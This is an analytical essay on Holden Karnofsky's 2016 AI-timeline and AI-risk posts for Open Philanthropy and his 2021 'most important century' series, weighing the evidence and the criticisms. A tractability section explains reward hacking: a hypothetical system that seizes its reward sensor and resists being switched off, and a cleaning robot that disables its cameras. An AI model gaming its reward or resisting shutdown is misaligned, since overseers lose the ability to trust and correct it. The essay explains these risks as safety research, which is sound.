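Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Robustness here means how little a probability would be likely to change with further research. For example, someone might give heads a 50% chance both for a coin they have tossed a thousand times and for a bent coin they have just picked up, but they should expect to revise only the second estimate after a few more tosses.

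Karnofsky was fairly confident that a "maximally thorough investigation" of the question would arrive at a probability of 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. Both figures are lower bounds, and the 1% is the minimum he would still defend if much of his reasoning turned out to be wrong. He gave no upper bound and no date by which he thought transformative AI more likely than not. Readers who took 10% as his central estimate would have thought him more sceptical than he was.

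Karnofsky wrote that without the figure, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but that he would not have ranked it so highly.

### What surveys and hardware trends contributed

Karnofsky discussed expert surveys first, because he thought many readers would expect them to be the best evidence, and then gave them little weight. He considered one of them the most useful. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how they contacted 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013 and asked when high-level machine intelligence would exist, assuming no major disruption to science. They got 170 replies. Karnofsky used only the answers from the 100 most-cited living AI researchers, of whom 29 had replied:

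| Chance that high-level machine intelligence exists | Median year | Mean year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

On either average, these researchers estimated a 10% chance that something Karnofsky thought mostly harder to achieve than transformative AI would arrive before 2036. He was right to leave out the other groups. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the largest consisted of 72 people from a conference on artificial general intelligence, who were also the most willing to respond.

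But 29 people is a small sample, and those who replied may have been unusual. To test this, the survey's organisers pressed 17 of the most-cited researchers who had not answered. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015), a study written for Open Philanthropy, reports that only two of them then replied, and that both gave earlier dates than the average. Two replies are too few to show whether the original respondents were unusual.

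Karnofsky's main complaint was that the respondents were guessing. Hardly any of them had built a model or broken the question into parts, as good forecasters do. He also suspected biases in both directions. The estimates might be too early if enthusiasts were more willing to answer, or if researchers underestimated the obstacles in fields they didn't know. They might be too late if respondents extrapolated from past progress and missed how fast AI was growing. Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind, and backers had just committed $1 billion to OpenAI. Later surveys reached far more people, including 2,778 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), but a larger sample doesn't make each person's forecast more careful.

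Forecasts from hardware trends start with an estimate of how much computation a human brain does, then project when a computer of equal power will be affordable. One method implied that this power already cost about $3 an hour in 2015. Another implied that machines might compete with a person earning $100 an hour between 2027 and 2055. Muehlhauser placed "very little weight" on these forecasts. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the harder part. For example, computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain in computing power long before, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and built a home in the wild.

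Hardware forecasts and expert opinion agreed fairly well, but Muehlhauser pointed out that many experts had probably based their guesses on well-known hardware forecasts. He concluded that people knew very little about timing. His own 70% confidence interval for high-level machine intelligence was 10 to 120 years, and he expected he might give a different one if asked again. That interval is compatible with Karnofsky's 10%, but it is so wide that it is unlikely to have been the basis for his estimate.

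### Deep learning and the "core open problems"

Karnofsky drew his main evidence from AI research itself, and described two ways the field might develop. Each human skill might need its own method, so that software for reading scientific papers would have little in common with software for designing experiments. Progress would then require many separate discoveries. Or a few general methods might work for nearly everything, and progress could come quickly across many fields. He thought AI research and neuroscience were compatible with either possibility, but that deep learning had recently made the second more plausible.

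Dewey collected the examples from results that had impressed or surprised academic researchers. On a standard image recognition test, the best team's system missed the right label in its five best guesses for 28.2% of images in 2010 and 3.6% in 2015. A trained human missed it for 5.1%. In speech recognition, the error rate on one set of recordings fell from about 24% to about 8% between 2011 and 2015. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Another system reached roughly human performance on many Atari video games without being adjusted for each one.

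These results are better evidence that the learning method was general than that the resulting systems were. The researchers trained a separate copy of the Atari system for every game, and the image systems did badly on pictures unlike those in the test. Karnofsky claimed only that one to three further breakthroughs as broad as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI, and that nothing then known ruled this out.

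To judge how likely that was, he relied on three researchers who were also close friends. Dario Amodei had moved to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, where Chris Olah also worked. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.) Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. For several months the three had been drawing up a list of "core open problems", meaning kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Three other researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices.

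Karnofsky left it to the list's writers to decide whether to publish it, and reported only general impressions. The number of problems was not clearly large, several might share a solution, and some might be solved with more deep learning. None obviously required decades of trial and error or a better understanding of the brain. One problem that might cause a long delay was unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. Collectively, the researchers' opinions suggested at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, the same figure Karnofsky adopted.

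### Had people heard this before?

Some people told Karnofsky to discount such forecasts heavily because AI researchers had raised so many false alarms. He had asked Muehlhauser to look into the history, and *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) identified one clear period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science by 1978.

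Muehlhauser found that few experts after 1973 discussed human-level AI as something that might come soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks such as configuring computer orders. Karnofsky concluded that one period of excessive optimism did not count strongly against his estimate, though he admitted he might well have believed the optimists of that period.

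Muehlhauser's history also gives a reason for caution about Karnofsky's estimate, which relied on leading researchers who could not see a clear obstacle. Many leading researchers in the 1960s could not see one either, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, did. Muehlhauser considered Dreyfus the best early critic and thought his 1965 report on the methods of the day now seemed largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded to the report, and often misrepresented it when they did.

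Karnofsky also considered the objection that a claim this extreme needs unusually strong evidence. He partly agreed, but noted that there had been two such revolutions in the past 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300. By simple arithmetic, two revolutions in 10,000 years give a 0.4% chance of one in any 20-year period. One in 300 years gives about 7%, but that figure is biased upward because the window was chosen to include a revolution. This history makes another transition believable, but any higher estimate has to rest on evidence about AI.

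His other reply was that surveys implied a 90% chance of transformative AI well within 200 years. He relied on Müller and Bostrom's averages, which left out everyone who answered "never". Across their four groups, 28 of the 170 respondents, about one in six, said that the chance would never reach 90%. Including them would probably not move the median beyond 200 years, but it would show less agreement among experts.

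### Pascal's mugging again

In 2012 Karnofsky had objected to supporters of the Singularity Institute who multiplied enormous stakes by tiny probabilities. He now had to explain why he was not doing the same. He still rejected the argument that a probability must be fairly high because nobody can prove it is low. He defended his own estimate by saying that he had investigated the question, and that he would have lowered the estimate if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied or if his advisers had given lower odds.

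He also argued that 10% was large enough for him to tell apart from smaller probabilities, and offered two comparisons. He gave a chance of 5% or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same for an extremely effective drug against a broad range of cancers. (He excluded cases where AI was a main cause of the breakthrough.) Both might sound about as likely as transformative AI to someone who had not looked into them. But he could name several difficult steps for cultured meat, some of which would involve slow experiments and regulation, and he could not name similar steps for AI.

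He similarly compared AI with other changes that might transform the world, including very cheap clean energy and radically better manufacturing. He thought few of them, apart from pandemics, were much more likely than transformative AI over 20 years. AI also stood out because unexpected progress in it could speed up many of the others.

This is a good answer to the charge that his probability was tiny and made up to suit the conclusion. But the value of a grant also depends on how likely transformative AI is to cause a catastrophe and how likely the grant is to prevent it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the three probabilities are 10%, 10% and one in 10,000. The grant then has a one-in-a-million chance of averting disaster, and the old worry about tiny probabilities applies again.

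### How much an outsider could check

At the end of his discussion of the estimate, Karnofsky sorted his evidence by how fully an outsider could verify it. He did not expect the post to be highly convincing, because his view relied on many undocumented conversations.

| Evidence | Weight in the estimate | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and hardware trends | Low | Look up the data |
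| Recent progress in deep learning | Substantial | Read Dewey's examples, with some technical help |
| The possibility that a few general methods are enough | Substantial | Talk to experts in several fields |
| Core open problems | High | Become an expert, or build close relationships with some |

The most important evidence was therefore the hardest to check. Karnofsky trusted the people who wrote the list of problems because he knew them. He thought even publishing the list would not have helped much, because readers would still need to know whether its writers had chosen well.

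He acknowledged that his advisers were early in their careers, were not a representative sample, and were his friends. When discussing the surveys, he had noted that people who engage with such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology, but he did not apply this doubt to his advisers. Researchers willing to speculate for months, unpaid, about the path to transformative AI are an even more select group. He also discussed his conclusions with many other AI researchers and saw few signs that they found them clearly unreasonable, but those conversations were confidential and often short, so they are a weak check. He would have liked a long, structured exercise with leading researchers from different fields, but doubted that they would take part.

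He also hoped to learn from the record of past long-term predictions. But Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to score.

Yudkowsky later argued that estimates of this kind did harm. In 2025 he compared the people who gave them to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking steamship. While someone shouts for everyone to get to the lifeboats, this passenger announces that, by his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week. Yudkowsky believed that such statements gave false reassurance, and that Open Philanthropy's funding followed the longer timelines.

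In the Less Wrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a commenter quoted Karnofsky's remark that he would have ranked the cause lower without the 20-year estimate, as evidence that the possibility of early AI did influence grants. The commenter also called the passages on deep learning and the core open problems "pretty prescient". The reply is convincing about how Karnofsky used the estimate in 2016, when a 10% chance within 20 years was a reason for a funder to act. Yudkowsky's complaint applies better to the estimate's effect on readers, who could easily remember the 10% and forget the "at least".

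## May 2016: why AI risk became a priority for the funder

In the second of his May posts, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make a bigger bet on AI risk in 2016 than on any other cause, mainly by committing the time of senior staff, which was scarcer than money. He knew of few grants in the field that were ready to make, which he would normally have counted against a cause. He promised to review the decision in about a year.

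He applied Open Philanthropy's three usual tests. He thought AI risk did extremely well on importance and neglectedness, and reasonably well on tractability.

### Importance: misuse, accidents and other risks

Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, whether or not it became transformative. He mentioned benefits such as more accurate medical diagnosis, fewer traffic accidents, better translation and faster science. New technology had mostly improved people's lives in the past, often despite gloomy predictions. He also expected many people to work on the dangers of transformative AI once it was close. He did not think the AI systems of 2016 posed these dangers.

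He sorted the dangers into three groups:

- **Misuse.** Authoritarian rulers, terrorists or others who want power use AI to develop an enormously powerful technology. Karnofsky thought the damage could be "nearly limitless" and perhaps permanent.
- **Accidents.** An AI system does serious harm that its makers did not intend. They may have specified its goal badly, or the system may fail to notice that its surroundings have changed.
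- **Other risks.** The widespread use of AI harms people even though nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. His main example was automation that leaves many people with worse jobs and increases inequality.

Accidents might be hard to prevent because harmful behaviour can look like clever behaviour, or might appear only in complicated real situations that no test had covered. Institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might also skip precautions. Even so, Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, since he expected people to take measures against it. He had heard widely different opinions and thought he might change his mind within a year. His 2016 case for prioritising AI risk therefore did not assume that AI would probably escape human control.

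He gave job loss a lower priority because it would probably develop gradually, leaving time to respond, and was less likely to become a global catastrophe and somewhat less neglected. He called this ranking tentative. Because Open Philanthropy was interested in the worst outcomes, job loss could rank lower even if it were far more likely than a catastrophe.

### Competition and blame

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe later argued, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents directs attention to the last person or machine in a chain of causes. They gave the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the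 car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who might cut the project. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such pressures "structural", and also applied the term to AI's effects on society, such as job losses or an increased risk of nuclear war.

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to the terms "accident" and "misuse" in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future.) He thought "accident" excused developers who should have known better and "misuse" suggested a villain. He expected most of the danger to come from ordinary, somewhat selfish people who accept a small risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. Some readers replied that people do assign blame for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. Others found the distinction useful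 because newcomers tend to assume that any danger from AI must come from bad people.

The 2016 division works well enough for choosing research, because engineers can study badly specified goals while policy experts study misuse. Karnofsky also covered some structural causes, mentioning racing and job loss. But he treated racing as something that makes accidents worse, and the Uber case suggests it deserves more attention, since competition can lead people to switch off a safeguard that works. By 2017 Dewey was dividing the field into misalignment and "strategic risks", meaning risks from how influential people and institutions respond to advanced AI.

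### Would a 10% chance be enough?

Karnofsky considered 20 years a short time for a philanthropist, because many of philanthropy's past successes had taken a very long time to produce results, especially when donors were helping organisations and research fields to grow. He therefore treated a 10% chance within 20 years, which he had defended in his previous post, as urgent.

He also thought the stakes were so much higher than in American policy that they more than made up for the 90% chance that the work would not matter within 20 years. He published no calculation, but some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose the same budget could pay either for a policy reform that is certain to be worth $1 billion or for work on AI risk. The expected value of the AI work is S × p × c × a, where:

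- S is the loss if AI causes a catastrophe;
- p is the chance that transformative AI arrives within 20 years;
- c is the chance that it then causes a catastrophe;
- a is the share of that danger that the work removes.

| Invented case | S | p | c | a | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | $1,000 trillion | 10% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion |
| AI less likely to arrive | $1,000 trillion | 1% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | $0.5 billion |
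| Same, with higher stakes | $100,000 trillion | 1% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion |
| Same, with less useful work | $100,000 trillion | 1% | 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.05 billion |

On the starting guess, the AI work is worth five times as much as the reform, but only half as much if p falls to 1%. But $1,000 trillion is only about a decade of world output, and someone who counts all the future generations that a permanent catastrophe would affect could choose a much larger S. If the stakes are a hundred times higher, the AI work is worth far more than the reform even at 1%. With the same stakes and p, it is worth less than the reform if it removes only a millionth of the danger.

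A tenfold error in any of the four numbers changes the answer tenfold, so the least certain numbers matter most. Karnofsky had spent months on p and was highly confident that it was at least 1%. He had nothing comparable for a, which could be one in a hundred or one in a million, and would be negative if the work did harm. The result therefore depends mainly on the size of the stakes and on whether the work helps.

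The comparison also makes policy look better than it should. Open Philanthropy's estimates of reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year described unlikely best cases, as Karnofsky had pointed out, so the estimated value of a real reform would need to be discounted too.

### Neglectedness: two groups that rarely met

By 2016 AI research was a large field with plenty of academic and corporate money. Only a few organisations worked mainly on its risks, and most of them had ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky observed that few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning. Researchers with that experience had little professional reason to work on the risks. He wanted leading researchers to take charge of the technical questions and policy institutes to study how governments and companies should respond as AI advanced.

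Elon Musk, the largest private donor to the cause, was now giving his time and much of his money to OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale and thought interested government agencies were heavily constrained. But several wealthy AI laboratories had said they wanted to reduce the risks, so he worried they might do all the useful work without Open Philanthropy.

Money did attract academics. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) counted more than 40 academic publications by researchers the charity had funded with Musk and Open Philanthropy, about a year and a half after it awarded the grants. Other donors didn't soon make Open Philanthropy redundant either. It had given over $110 million by early 2019 and was potentially the largest funder in the area, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. This supports Karnofsky's judgement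 that the field was short of money, but it doesn't show how much good the money did.

### Tractability: a machine that changes its own score

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's "biggest reservation" about the cause. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and work on something so distant and poorly understood could easily be futile. He used to think AI methods would change so much before then that early technical work would be irrelevant. He gave this argument less weight once he took seriously the possibility of transformative AI within 20 years. He had also learned of many open problems that seemed worth working on regardless of when it arrived.

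The one he explained to non-technical readers was a system that tampers with its own reward. DeepMind's Atari program learned by trying moves on a game controller, with the score as its reward. It couldn't affect anything outside the game, so it could get a high reward only by playing well. A future system might be able to act in the wider world, and could then set the sensor that reports its reward to the maximum.

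Suppose, again with invented numbers, that honest work earns 50 points a minute and the sensor can report at most 100. Over 1,000 minutes, honest work earns 50,000 points. If the system instead spends ten minutes breaking into the sensor, earning nothing, and then collects 100 points a minute, it earns 99,000. It then loses 100 points for every minute it is switched off, so it scores higher if it can stop people from switching it off. This behaviour is the correct solution to the problem as the designers wrote it, and requires no malice or fault in the learning method.

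A system might not discover that it could tamper with the sensor until it was sophisticated and knew a lot about the world. It could therefore behave well in testing and start tampering only after people had put it to serious use. Karnofsky described the challenge as designing a system to pursue a real goal that it can observe only indirectly, rather than the signal that stands for that goal.

The example assumes a system that plans ahead to get as much reward as possible. A system that repeats whatever earned a reward in training would tamper with the sensor only if tampering had earned a reward then. The example describes a real flaw in the way designers set such tasks, but it doesn't show that every system trained with rewards would exploit that flaw.

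### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In June, Karnofsky added a link to a new paper for readers who wanted more on the technical challenges. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five kinds of accident, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
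- **Scalable oversight.** The robot has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, although people can check its decisions only occasionally.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot experiments with new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** The robot learns habits in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor.

They treated Karnofsky's example as a form of reward hacking. Even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to be computed by a physical device, and an agent with enough freedom could interfere with that device. They were particularly concerned about systems that get their reward from a person, because such a system could get more reward by coercing or harming that person.

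Amodei and colleagues suggested several defences, but thought a full solution would be very difficult. Designers could have the system predict the results of its plans, and penalise any plan to replace the reward. They could also leave a deliberate weakness as a trip wire and stop the system if it exploited the weakness, though a very capable system might recognise the trap.

They avoided stories about superintelligence because they thought these could lead to needlessly speculative discussion. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) similarly called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The cleaning robot example gave machine learning researchers problems they could work on with ordinary methods. For instance, they could build a simple simulated room full of vases and test whether an agent learned to avoid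 the vases without being told to.

Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper, in a short note with the same title, to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the cause was. The paper is good evidence that useful-looking experiments were possible in 2016, but weaker evidence that their results would apply to far more capable systems. Karnofsky disclosed that four of the paper's six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. They included Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, whose views had also shaped his 10% estimate, so he relied on some of the same people to judge both timing and tractability.

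### Starting before anyone had solutions

Karnofsky thought early research could be worthwhile even if its results proved useless, because it would increase the number of technically skilled people who had thought about the risks. A research community is hard to build without concrete problems to work on. Open Philanthropy had taken a similar approach to immigration policy, supporting groups for their leadership and mission without expecting quick results. The argument for early research is reasonable, but a funder could use it to defend almost any grant that employs capable researchers, so it is little help in telling good grants from bad ones.

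The best-known objection to starting early came from Andrew Ng, one of the researchers on the 2008 AAAI panel. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky had found no systematic argument for Ng's view that such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. In an August podcast from the Future of Life Institute (2016), the host asked why people would not solve overpopulation now, if they could, to avoid it later, but conceded that cost might be a reason.

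The economist Robin Hanson had spoken to Karnofsky a few weeks before the post. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016) records his doubts about a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk. A central part of his objection was that resources spent now would not be available later, when people would understand the problem better.

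Hanson's advice makes sense if the danger is distant and a funder can quickly buy the necessary research once the danger is closer. Events have supported Karnofsky on this point, because the leading AI systems of 2026 still use deep learning and research on it from 2016 has stayed relevant. Amodei and colleagues had also discussed training a model to predict a reward, including one based on human feedback, and developers later used this method to make chatbots follow instructions. But the method also made chatbots more useful and easier to sell, so its overall effect on the risks is harder to judge.

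### Asking researchers outside the circle

Before publishing the post, Open Philanthropy's staff discussed their plans with AI researchers they did not already know well, and made a particular effort to approach sceptics. They requested 35 conversations and held 25. About three quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest with students or junior researchers.

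Karnofsky found fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of the researchers seemed to support his general views and goals, but most had spent little time thinking about the risks. A couple were highly sceptical. A few prominent researchers whom he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk.

Even if all ten people who had not talked were strong sceptics, they and the couple of strong sceptics he met would make up only about a third of the 35. But Open Philanthropy had not chosen the 35 at random, and the conversations were confidential. Some researchers may also have been polite because they were talking to a funder that planned to spend money in their field.

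The conversations show that a fair number of serious researchers did not find the plan absurd, which mattered because the funder needed their cooperation. They also support Karnofsky's claim that the cause was neglected. They are weak evidence about the size of the danger, since most of the researchers had hardly considered it. They made Karnofsky only slightly more positive about the cause.

### The worry about an echo chamber

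Karnofsky ended the post with several reservations. One was that Open Philanthropy's closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing its belief in the cause too strongly. That September, he called effective altruists the nearest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group", valuable as both collaborators and critics. He had also become more interested in simple arguments with surprising conclusions and no obvious flaws, which he had previously distrusted.

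The essay *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, posted on an effective altruism forum, compared the movement to a three-year-old girl whose parents gave her a sticker chart to reward good behaviour. One morning they found her covering the chart with stickers herself, much as Karnofsky's imaginary machine had done. A movement can make the same mistake if it measures its success by the approval and money its members give each other.

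Karnofsky was right to worry, because so much of his evidence came from a few friends. Later progress in AI has nevertheless supported their belief that deep learning might go much further, but it is weaker evidence for their views on the danger.

### Publicity and regulation

Karnofsky feared that drawing attention to AI risk could do harm. He thought such attention had already contributed to inaccurate media stories, which might lead to hasty regulation. Researchers who opposed such regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of risk. He wanted Open Philanthropy to keep mentioning AI's benefits and to rely on technical experts when choosing research.

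Some of the coverage was as he feared. In a September 2016 article for philanthropists, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the writer coined "Terminator Factor" for the film jokes that everyone seemed to make about the subject, but thought large grants would help people take the risks seriously. Sober research also attracted attention. Bloomberg, The Verge and MIT Technology Review all covered *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, according to a MIRI newsletter that the Future of Life Institute republished.

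Karnofsky believed that government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful. It might slow down useful, low-risk systems, or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that people he paid to study misuse would have an incentive to seek as much attention as possible. But he thought AI risk was already so prominent that governments might act too soon anyway. He was therefore interested in funding careful public analysis of whether and when to regulate, even if the analysts argued against regulation for the foreseeable future.

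That summer the White House asked the public for comments on AI, including its "safety and control issues", but hasty regulation did not follow. By early 2019 governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought regulators' lack of resources and competence was usually the biggest obstacle to changing companies' incentives through regulation. The European Union did not adopt its broad AI law until 2024. Karnofsky had worried too much about early regulation and should have given more thought to whether governments would be ready when they needed to act. His argument for starting early applies to regulators as well as researchers, because both need years to build expertise.

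He also acknowledged that catastrophic accidents might turn out to be fairly easy to prevent, in which case early work would look like a waste. No such catastrophe has happened, but in 2026 developers still have no reliable way to stop AI systems from gaming their rewards.

The review he had promised came in 2017. Open Philanthropy had recommended about $11 million in AI grants during 2016, out of more than $100 million in total grants. Its staff felt much better informed about AI risk and still thought it a highly promising cause, but did not think they could point to any tangible impact yet.

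## 2021: the claim that this could be the most important century

By 2021 Open Philanthropy was giving away tens of millions of dollars to try to improve the far future, largely because its staff believed that AI might soon change the world permanently. They had never set out that belief in one place where an outsider could easily read and criticise it. Karnofsky told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that this was "driving me crazy" (*Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, 2021).

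The reasoning was scattered across conversations, whiteboards and Google Docs. Open Philanthropy had started a project called Worldview Investigations to write up the main parts as technical reports that a sceptic could examine. But the reports were long and dense, and nobody had explained how they fitted together, so Karnofsky wrote the "most important century" series to do that.

Karnofsky also had a practical motive. Open Philanthropy had more money for the long-run future than it could find good uses for, and he thought this was partly because so few people shared its picture of the world. He was rarely excited to fund people who didn't share it, so a series that changed readers' minds might help him find projects.

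As in 2016, his argument did not depend on a tiny probability. He told Wiblin that if there were only a 0.1% chance that this was the most important century, he was not sure Open Philanthropy's decisions would still make sense, but he believed the chance was much higher.

### A personal blog instead of an official post

The series consisted of 11 posts on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, from *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* on 13 July 2021 to *Call to vigilance* on 14 September. Karnofsky also published a guest post on misalignment and added supplements, including two on what he considered the series' weakest points. *The Most Important Century*, a PDF of the whole series, is more than 200 pages long. Readers could also listen to the series as a podcast or buy it for Kindle at 99 cents, the lowest price the store allowed.

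For people who wanted only the outline, Karnofsky wrote a short summary, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*. In its acknowledgements he thanked his sister, his wife Daniela Amodei and Elie Hassenfeld for reading the earliest drafts, and ten "beta readers" for telling him what did and did not make sense. Some of these readers were insiders, including Alexander Berger, by then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, and Amodei, who had just co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario.

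In 2016 Karnofsky had written about AI for Open Philanthropy, with detailed definitions and long lists of reservations, and had worried that the subject could make the organization look alarmist. In 2021 he wrote on his own blog, where he made jokes and drew cartoons about corn. He admitted that his thesis had a "wacky, sci-fi feel" and tried to persuade readers not to be put off by it. He compared humanity to passengers on a plane speeding down a runway who discuss how to make their seatbelts comfortable or whose fault the noise is.

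### The argument in steps

Karnofsky repeated one diagram throughout the series to help readers keep their place. In words, his argument is roughly this:

1. Technology could eventually produce a stable civilisation that spreads across the galaxy and is very unlike anything today.
2. AI that automates scientific research, which he called PASTA, could bring that future about in years or decades instead of many thousands of years.
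3. People will probably develop such AI this century.
4. The way they handle the change could decide who controls the resulting civilisation and what its values are.
5. Therefore this could be the most important century there will ever be.

The second step depends on economic models, and the third on forecasts by Open Philanthropy's researchers. Karnofsky thought a galaxy-wide civilisation could be a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between, and he wanted readers to take the stakes seriously rather than get excited.

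### What "most important" means

Karnofsky separated two meanings in a supplement, Cold Takes' *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, and gave rough odds for each on the assumption that people develop PASTA this century:

| Most important for | What happens | Odds, given PASTA |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events, so this is their best chance to influence what follows | At least 50% |
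| All intelligent life in the galaxy | Enough of the values of future civilisations become fixed, for billions of years | At least 25% |

He put the chance of such AI by 2100 at about two thirds. Multiplying this by the odds for each meaning gives at least one third for the first and one sixth for the second, close to the 15–30% he gave elsewhere in the series for the claim "in one sense or another".

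Karnofsky addressed the objection that earlier centuries mattered more because they led to this one. He replied that nobody could have predicted those effects, whereas people close to the transition might be able to steer it. He also imagined the first bacteria claiming to live in the most important five billion years, and a digital person in 2080 claiming to live in the most important decade. He thought all of them could be right, because change keeps getting faster.

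### Why he called every view of the future wild

For years, Karnofsky doubted all this mainly because it seemed absurd to think he lived at such a special time. He answered that doubt in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* with a timeline of the galaxy that covers about 15 billion years, including some 1.4 billion for our descendants to settle the whole galaxy. He based the 1.4 billion figure on the speed of a fast existing spacecraft and thought it was probably a massive overestimate. On this scale, the first computers, the first space flights and the start of the settlement of the galaxy happen at practically the same moment.

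He then considered two people who disagree with him. The "conservative" thinks humanity will settle the galaxy, but only after 500 or even 100,000 years. On a chart 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel stands for 15 million years, so a delay of 100,000 years moves settlement by less than a hundredth of a pixel. The conservative still has to believe that we are among the first of a vast number of people, living just as an almost lifeless galaxy starts to fill.

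The "sceptic" thinks it will never happen. Settling other planets may be impossible, people may not want to do it, or humanity may die out first. Karnofsky thought the combined probability of such outcomes was more than 50%, but he found it strange to be nearly certain of them so soon after people had built their first computers and spaceships. He also told Wiblin that even if humanity stays on Earth, we live in the brief period of the fastest economic growth there will ever be.

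Karnofsky would have found our situation more ordinary if other species had already filled the galaxy, or if space travel looked hopeless. Instead, space travel looks possible and the galaxy looks empty, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. He relied on a 2018 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to suggest that intelligent life is extremely rare (Common Dreams, 2021). If so, we have already passed the hardest steps. He said that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would make him much less confident, because whatever had stopped those beings from spreading would probably stop us too.

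This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the thesis merely because it makes our time special. But it applies to an era, not a century. There are 1,000 centuries in 100,000 years, and the timeline gives no reason to pick ours. Karnofsky accepted that the conservative view "doesn't have the same urgency" for people alive now. He needed the arguments about growth and AI to make the case for urgency.

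### Digital people

In the series, digital people are conscious people who exist as software. Karnofsky explained the idea with the American football player Jerry Rice, who looked a little more realistic in each year's edition of a video game. If the simulation kept improving, it would eventually respond to everything exactly as Rice would. Digital people could live in virtual worlds, make copies of themselves and run much faster than human brains.

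Digital people make the first step of the argument easier to picture, because they could live wherever there were computers and energy, including near other stars. Copying them would also multiply the number of minds doing research. They raise the moral stakes too, since most of the people who ever live might be digital. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he started out wanting fewer people to die of malaria, and that caring about all people had led him to care about digital people. He compared himself to a jazz fan who begins with Louis Armstrong and ends up loving music that sounds to everyone else like screeching into a horn.

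All this matters much less if software cannot be conscious. Karnofsky used a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers to argue that it can be. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a device that sends the same signals. You would notice nothing, because the rest of your brain would carry on as before. The same would be true as the surgeon replaced all the others, one by one. A digital copy of you would insist that it was conscious for the same reasons you do.

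That shows the copy would talk and reason like you, but it doesn't settle the disputed question of whether the copy would feel anything. Karnofsky admitted that nobody understands consciousness, but thought people would befriend digital people anyway. If he is wrong that digital people would be conscious, a galaxy full of them might contain nobody who could be happy or suffer, and much of the moral case would disappear. Humans could still lose control of events, because unconscious machines could take over just as well.

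### Lock-in

Lock-in means that whoever holds power, or whichever ideology is dominant, stays in place indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years. Many emperors would have liked this. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a supplement from November 2021, listed what had stopped them and how technology might remove each obstacle:

| Why societies have kept changing | What could end this |
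|---|---|
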